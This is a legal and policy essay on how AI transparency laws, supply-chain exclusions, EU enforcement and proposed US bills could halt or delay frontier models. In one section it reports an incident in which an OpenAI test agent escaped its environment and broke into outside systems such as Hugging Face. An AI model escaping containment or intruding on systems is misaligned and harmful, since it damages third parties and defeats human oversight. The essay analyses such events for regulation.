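California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, tests how much a state can require an AI company to publish. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law does not require developers to publish the data itself, their models' weights or their system designs, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

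Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that could apply to the speech claim. The most lenient, from the case *Zauderer*, allows a state to require factual and uncontroversial statements if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. Under *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, the requirement must directly advance the state's interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The third standard, strict scrutiny, applies if the speech is not commercial.

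On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the decision. Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare models. For example, a doctor might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has mostly limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but saw a "distinct possibility" that it would. Later evidence might show that the summaries do little to help customers, or that the law demands more than it needs to.

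xAI's weakest argument so far concerns trade secrets. Bernal found its claims too general, and Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries. If a competitor can comply without revealing anything valuable, xAI has to explain why it cannot.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the state, which argues that large technology companies control information the public needs. At the hearing on November 18, the three judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's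 Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so the judges could side with California without deciding whether the law demands too much. But if they explain which standard applies, their reasoning could affect SB 53 and similar laws elsewhere.

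Those laws require more judgment than AB 2013 does. The Ninth Circuit has treated requirements to disclose facts differently from requirements to give judgments. It upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. But it blocked a California law requiring online services to report on risks to children, partly because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. It also blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle topics such as racism and misinformation, though it suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies.

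A climate ruling in November 2026 drew a similar distinction. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California may require companies to publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but that the court temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

On this pattern, the parts of SB 53 most likely to survive review are those that require companies to disclose facts, such as a model's release date or an incident that has already happened. The safety framework should also be fairly secure where it describes procedures the company chose itself. A duty to publish an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe would be much more vulnerable, because scientists disagree about how to estimate it. The confidential summaries of internal risks that California requires may be easier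 to defend, since the company reports to a regulator and not to the public. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts where possible and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question.

### Montana's right to compute

A legislature can also write a strict test into a statute, so that the test applies whether or not computation counts as speech. Montana did this in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. Under the act, state restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act defines such an interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve through less restrictive means.

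A Montana cap on training would therefore face something close to strict scrutiny, whereas an ordinary business regulation would face only the rational basis test. The state would have to explain why testing, security duties or vetted access could not achieve the same aim. A reporting duty would probably be easier to defend, since it need not stop anyone from using a computer. The act lists some aims that count as compelling, including risk management for AI-controlled critical infrastructure and protection against fraud and harmful deepfakes. The list does not mention catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would be very unlikely to consider preventing mass deaths a minor interest.

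If the legislature made large training runs illegal, the state might argue that they no longer served "lawful purposes" and that the act therefore did not protect them. This reading would leave the act with almost no effect, so a court should reject it and ask whether the purpose would be lawful without the disputed restriction.

The act's practical reach is small because it does not bind Congress or other states, and Montana's legislature can amend it or make an exception in a later law. It may have more influence as a model. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version, and Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025. New Hampshire legislators proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution, where a later legislature would find it much harder to set aside.

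### The supply-chain exclusion and its milder alternatives

Congress wrote a necessity test into a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. The law lets the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems when an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

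Secretary Pete Hegseth used this power against Anthropic in March 2026, after the company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal letter repeated the statute's words about less intrusive measures.

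Anthropic challenged the exclusion in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March, the court (2026) temporarily blocked the government's actions and criticized the department for failing to consider milder measures. On August 27, it ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that Hegseth failed to make the reasoned determination the statute requires.

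In its records, the department said several times that no milder measure was available, but it never discussed one. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none described an alternative. The department's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

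The failure to consider milder measures was only one ground for the ruling. The court also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. On milder measures, the court asked whether Hegseth had properly considered them, and did not need to find that a particular one would have worked. It did identify an obvious alternative. The department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems, and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The government replied that this would not stop contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The judge found no sign of that concern in Michael's memorandum, and noted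 that ordinary procurement rules also seem to cover subcontractors.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a second designation of Anthropic, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic argued that Hegseth was wrong to see immediate designation as the only reasonable option, but the court quickly rejected that argument, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates.

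Two courts have considered whether milder measures were available, and they reached opposite results under different statutes. The statutes define risk differently. The second also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the D.C. Circuit read that phrase as requiring no malice. The judges also differed in how much they trusted the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over military technology during a war. The California judge accepted that national security calls for deference, but still required evidence that the department had considered the matter.

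The designation under the second law remains in force for government contractors, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November.

A legislature that wanted a similar test for frontier AI would need to do more than copy the words "less intrusive measures". It could require the agency to name the alternatives it had rejected, explain what danger would remain under each, and give the developer that explanation with the order. A court could then review the agency's actual reasons without deciding for itself how dangerous the model was.

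## When a regulator may halt or delay a model

Many proposals try to avoid choosing between blunt and targeted regulation by giving developers duties such as testing and reporting, and letting officials stop a model if those duties fail to contain a danger. This approach fits the proportionality test well in principle because the government uses its harshest measure last. How well it fits in practice depends largely on what officials must show before stopping a model, who decides, and whether people can use the model in the meantime.

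### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the sole power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office (JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*). It can demand documents from a developer (European Commission's *Article 91*). If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. A warning from the AI Act's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation.

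Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with the basic duties on documentation and representation, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses.

The article lists these measures from mild to severe but doesn't require the Commission to try them in that order. The Commission can ask for better safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, though a clear evidence requirement matters more there. Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to ask for better safeguards.

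An EU court would probably reject that reading. The Commission must still respect the general principle of proportionality, and the word "necessary" gives a judge reason to ask whether a repair would have been enough. But legislators could have avoided the doubt by applying the evidence requirement to both clauses.

Before the Commission requests anything from a developer, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it, but the developer cannot insist on one. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the danger, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The US Commerce Department reached a similar result with Anthropic in June, but only after its order had taken two models offline. In the EU, customers could keep using the model during the talks.

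Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction. A developer's main protections are its procedural rights under Article 94 and its right to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Article 94 borrows from EU product law and normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect.

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also covers only the European market, so an American laboratory could withdraw its model from Europe and keep using it to build the next one. A recall is a powerful remedy for misuse by European customers, at least if the developer hosts the model, but it does very little about loss of control inside a laboratory.

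### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of harm on the scale used in the state laws, about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

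The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order, which would need a written finding, expire after 90 days, and be renewable only with a new finding. Together, the two orders could hold back a model for 135 days without a renewal.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. Each order would have to state the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. The developer could then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and, if it lost there, appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

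The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million for a single violation, at $10 million a day. Deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. FRONTIER would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But that might not stop a repeat of the June order, because Commerce based that order on the danger of foreign military intelligence services using the models. A future secretary could avoid the FRONTIER procedure by giving the same reason.

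Apart from the emergency power, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor with continuing access to their records. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller companies would not need an assessor, so if one built something dangerous, the secretary would have to learn of it from the company's own reports or from someone else.

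The assessors would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles a proportionality test that has a balancing step but no necessity step. A model with $1 trillion in expected benefits and a 10 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage would pass, since the expected damage is $500 billion. It would pass even if a $1 million safeguard could remove most of the danger. The assessors should also have to ask whether the developer has left out a cheap precaution.

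Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than it and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

### A judge's order first

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, uses nearly the same harm threshold but gives the decision to a court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

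FRONTIER lets the secretary stop the model first and defend the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until a judge is persuaded. If the hearing takes ten days, the draft spares the developer ten days of lost business when the model is harmless, but exposes the public for those ten days when it is dangerous. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in other emergencies, so a well-written bill could keep the delay short. A judge who wanted firm proof would be a bigger obstacle, because testers can rarely say how likely a disaster is or when it will happen.

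The draft also covers fewer dangers than FRONTIER. Under the draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. FRONTIER also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Commerce apparently could not use Anthropic's procedure to stop a model that gave expert help with nerve gas.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, is among the companies it would regulate. Anthropic has an obvious interest in putting a judge between itself and the department that shut down its models. That doesn't make the idea bad, since any developer that has fallen out with an administration would benefit from the same protection.

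The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The trigger concerns future harm, so Commerce would not have to wait for a disaster of that size. But the first judge to apply it would have no past case for comparison.

### Kill switches, approvals and waiting periods

Other proposals would let officials act on less evidence, or would hold a model back until someone had checked it.

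The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, provides for responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down. Companies would have to maintain ways to do this, which could include cutting off users (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). This duty imposes little burden and makes every later order more useful, because a shutdown order works only if someone has worked out how to carry it out. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* adds that the Department of Homeland Security could shut down systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm".

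A trigger based on capability is easier to meet than one based on imminent risk. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software may be capable of catastrophic harm even if its developer gives it only to hospitals. Capability also remains when the developer improves its security, so a shutdown on this ground could continue indefinitely.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Schiff thinks voluntary promises cannot work because the industry has "too much profit motive" and companies that slow down for safety fall behind (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. If so, the bill would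 at least have to settle in public some of the questions Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions* about the administration's unpublished framework, such as which models it covers.

An older Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set a weaker condition for release. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As described there, they would only have to take part in the program. That is a much lighter burden than winning approval, but it may also achieve little. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to the administration's plans in May, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

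The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three main bills, combines several of these powers. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or with customers. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary would also have an emergency power, which one sponsor describes as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

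Dario Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, whether or not anyone has found a danger. It also suggests mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

| Proposal | What stops the model | Who decides | Until then, the model is |
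|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | On the market |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | In use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Capacity for catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | In use |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | In use |
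| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of commerce | In use |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Unreleased |
| Amodei's outline | A large jump in ability | Nobody; the wait is automatic | Barred from helping to build its successor |

Amodei's wait is blunt, since it covers safe and dangerous models alike, but it could still burden a developer less than a targeted suspension with no end date. The burden depends on how often the company produces a much stronger model. If it does so every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days keeps each model out of AI research for a third to a half of its time as the company's best. If it does so every two years, the wait takes up about a tenth of that time. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule adjusts to the pace of progress in the same way but lasts at least three times as long.

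A mandatory wait for much stronger models needs a definition of "much stronger", and companies could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements. It also needs someone to test the model during the wait and a power to extend it if the results are bad. Without these, the wait would only postpone the danger by two or three months.

### High and low triggers

A high threshold for halting or delaying a model spares developers unnecessary stops, but it may let officials act only when it is too late. Lowering the threshold lets officials respond to more dangers but also leads to more false alarms. The right level depends on how much damage is possible and what other measures officials could take.

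If testers found a serious weakness in a released model, officials could order a repair or suspend the model for a month. In this invented example, the repair would cost $20 million and remove 60 percent of the danger, while the suspension would cost $400 million and remove 95 percent. An order is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected damage it prevents. The table gives the lowest chance of an attack that would justify each order.

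| Choice | Attack causing $1 billion in damage | Attack causing $100 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rather than nothing | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Suspension rather than nothing | 42% | 0.42% |
| Suspension rather than repair | Never | 1.1% |

The last row corresponds to the necessity step. Suspending the model removes 35 percentage points more of the danger than repairing it does, and costs $380 million more. If an attack would cause $1 billion in damage, that extra protection is worth at most $350 million, so suspension is not worth the additional cost even if the attack is certain.

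The FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft bill both allow a halt once the possible damage reaches about $1 billion, but neither gives a probability. If the possible damage is $100 billion, a 2 percent chance justifies a suspension, but a judge might hesitate to call that "imminent". A better trigger would demand less certainty as the possible damage rose, and would require officials to compare a halt with the best available repair.

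The second and third rows also show why officials need milder powers. If officials can order a repair, they should suspend the model only when the chance of the larger attack is above 1.1 percent. Without that power, the threshold falls to 0.42 percent. A government that can only warn or shut down therefore has good reason to shut models down more often, as Commerce may have done in June.

In May, President Trump pulled a draft executive order on pre-release review, saying he did not want a "blocker" that would endanger the US lead over China (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft had given the government up to 90 days to review a new model. The final order reduced this to 30, which David Sacks called "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive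 order*). Sacks also expected the review to cover only models that greatly advance hacking ability, not minor new versions.

Sacks wanted to avoid reviews that delay a release, which is a sensible limit because most new versions add little danger. But officials would then have to finish each review in the time the developer already planned to spend preparing the release. If they found a serious problem on the last day, they would have to choose between allowing the release and delaying it.

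*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes FRONTIER but objects that the government could act only on very large events, even though it would see a great deal.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

An incident from July 2026 supports that objection. During an evaluation at OpenAI, an agent using two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21 (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

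Under FRONTIER, this would probably count as a loss of control that OpenAI had to report. To restrict the tests, however, the secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The intrusion was serious, but nothing reported about it comes close to that scale. The secretary might argue that the next escape could be far worse, but a cautious lawyer would doubt that this made the danger imminent.

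A proportionate response would have placed very little burden on OpenAI. Officials could have told the company to keep such tests off the internet until an outsider had checked its containment. FRONTIER allows restrictions milder than a full suspension, but only after the secretary has met the same high threshold that a suspension requires. Below that threshold, the government could fine OpenAI for failing to report or for breaking its own safety framework, but a fine would not necessarily fix the containment.

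Lieu's bill might have the opposite problem. An agent that breaks into companies without instructions could well be capable of catastrophic harm, so Homeland Security might be able to act at once. But the prototype would have been just as capable after OpenAI repaired its test environment, so the capability trigger would still be met, even though a careful department would lift the order at that point.

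Giving each measure its own trigger solves both problems. A near miss should be enough to justify an order to repair the specific fault. Evidence that the repair had failed, or that no repair could come in time, should be enough to justify a short suspension. A longer suspension should require a reasoned finding that a court can review. Rasser's proposal for escalating remedies comes close to this. FRONTIER's provisional and final orders already provide most of the stronger measures, and it mainly lacks a repair order that officials could use earlier.

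### Delays that nobody chose

A regulator also needs enough staff to use its power to stop models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed release gate run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. The agency would therefore need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

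If five laboratories each released six models a year, the government would need to assess 30 models. One team that took three weeks over each could finish about 17, so 13 would still be waiting at the end of the year. Under an approval system such as MONITOR's, those models would stay off the market although nobody had found anything wrong with them. The staff shortage would therefore cap deployment, which would be hard to defend at the necessity step because hiring a second team would achieve the same protection with far less delay.

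Where models stay in use until someone objects, a backlog would let 13 models reach the public before anyone had assessed them. If legislators gave the agency a deadline and treated silence as approval, they would only move the risk from developers to the public. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private market. That favors SAFE's government evaluators over the private assessors in FRONTIER and MONITOR, if Congress pays for enough government evaluators.

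SAFE also has a timing problem. The secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues object is very long at the present pace of AI. The delay also reverses the usual order, because the secretary could halt a model before having the federal standards or most of the inspections that might make a halt unnecessary. State laws would continue to apply, which helps, but they mostly require disclosure and don't let anyone order a repair. Congress could reduce the problem by starting the repair orders and embedded evaluators along with the emergency power, even if the detailed standards took longer.

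### Whether graduated powers settle the argument

Graduated powers work better than a permanent cap or duties alone for dangers that testers can find and developers can fix. People who fear AI-assisted hacking get a way to stop a dangerous model, and developers of safe models lose almost nothing. The two sides may still disagree about how likely an attack must be to justify halting or delaying a model, but they would be arguing about particular models and repairs, and new evidence could change their minds.

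This arrangement does much less to address the concern of people such as Scher and colleagues, who think the worst dangers may give no usable warning. If they are right, officials who must first find that a particular model is dangerous will act too late, however quickly the court sits. Lowering the threshold for a halt doesn't fully solve this problem. If officials could halt any advanced model because no test had ruled out a catastrophe, every such model would qualify today, and the emergency power would become a cap that the secretary could impose or lift at will. Congress would then have avoided deciding on a cap by leaving the decision to one official.

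The SAFE AI Act handles this more openly. It would let CAISI require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight and to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what they put into developing them. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. These restrictions are blunt, but officials could impose them without falsely claiming that a particular model was about to kill 50 people.

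A measured speed-up in model improvement would be a better trigger for such a power than imminent harm, because the purpose is to slow the process before it produces a dangerous model. Congress could, for instance, let CAISI set a limit once an independent evaluator found that a company's models were improving at twice an earlier rate and that the company could no longer test each one before using it to build the next. The limit could lapse after six months unless the evaluator made both findings again. A company could avoid the limit altogether by hiring more testers or by keeping its newest model out of research until testing was finished.
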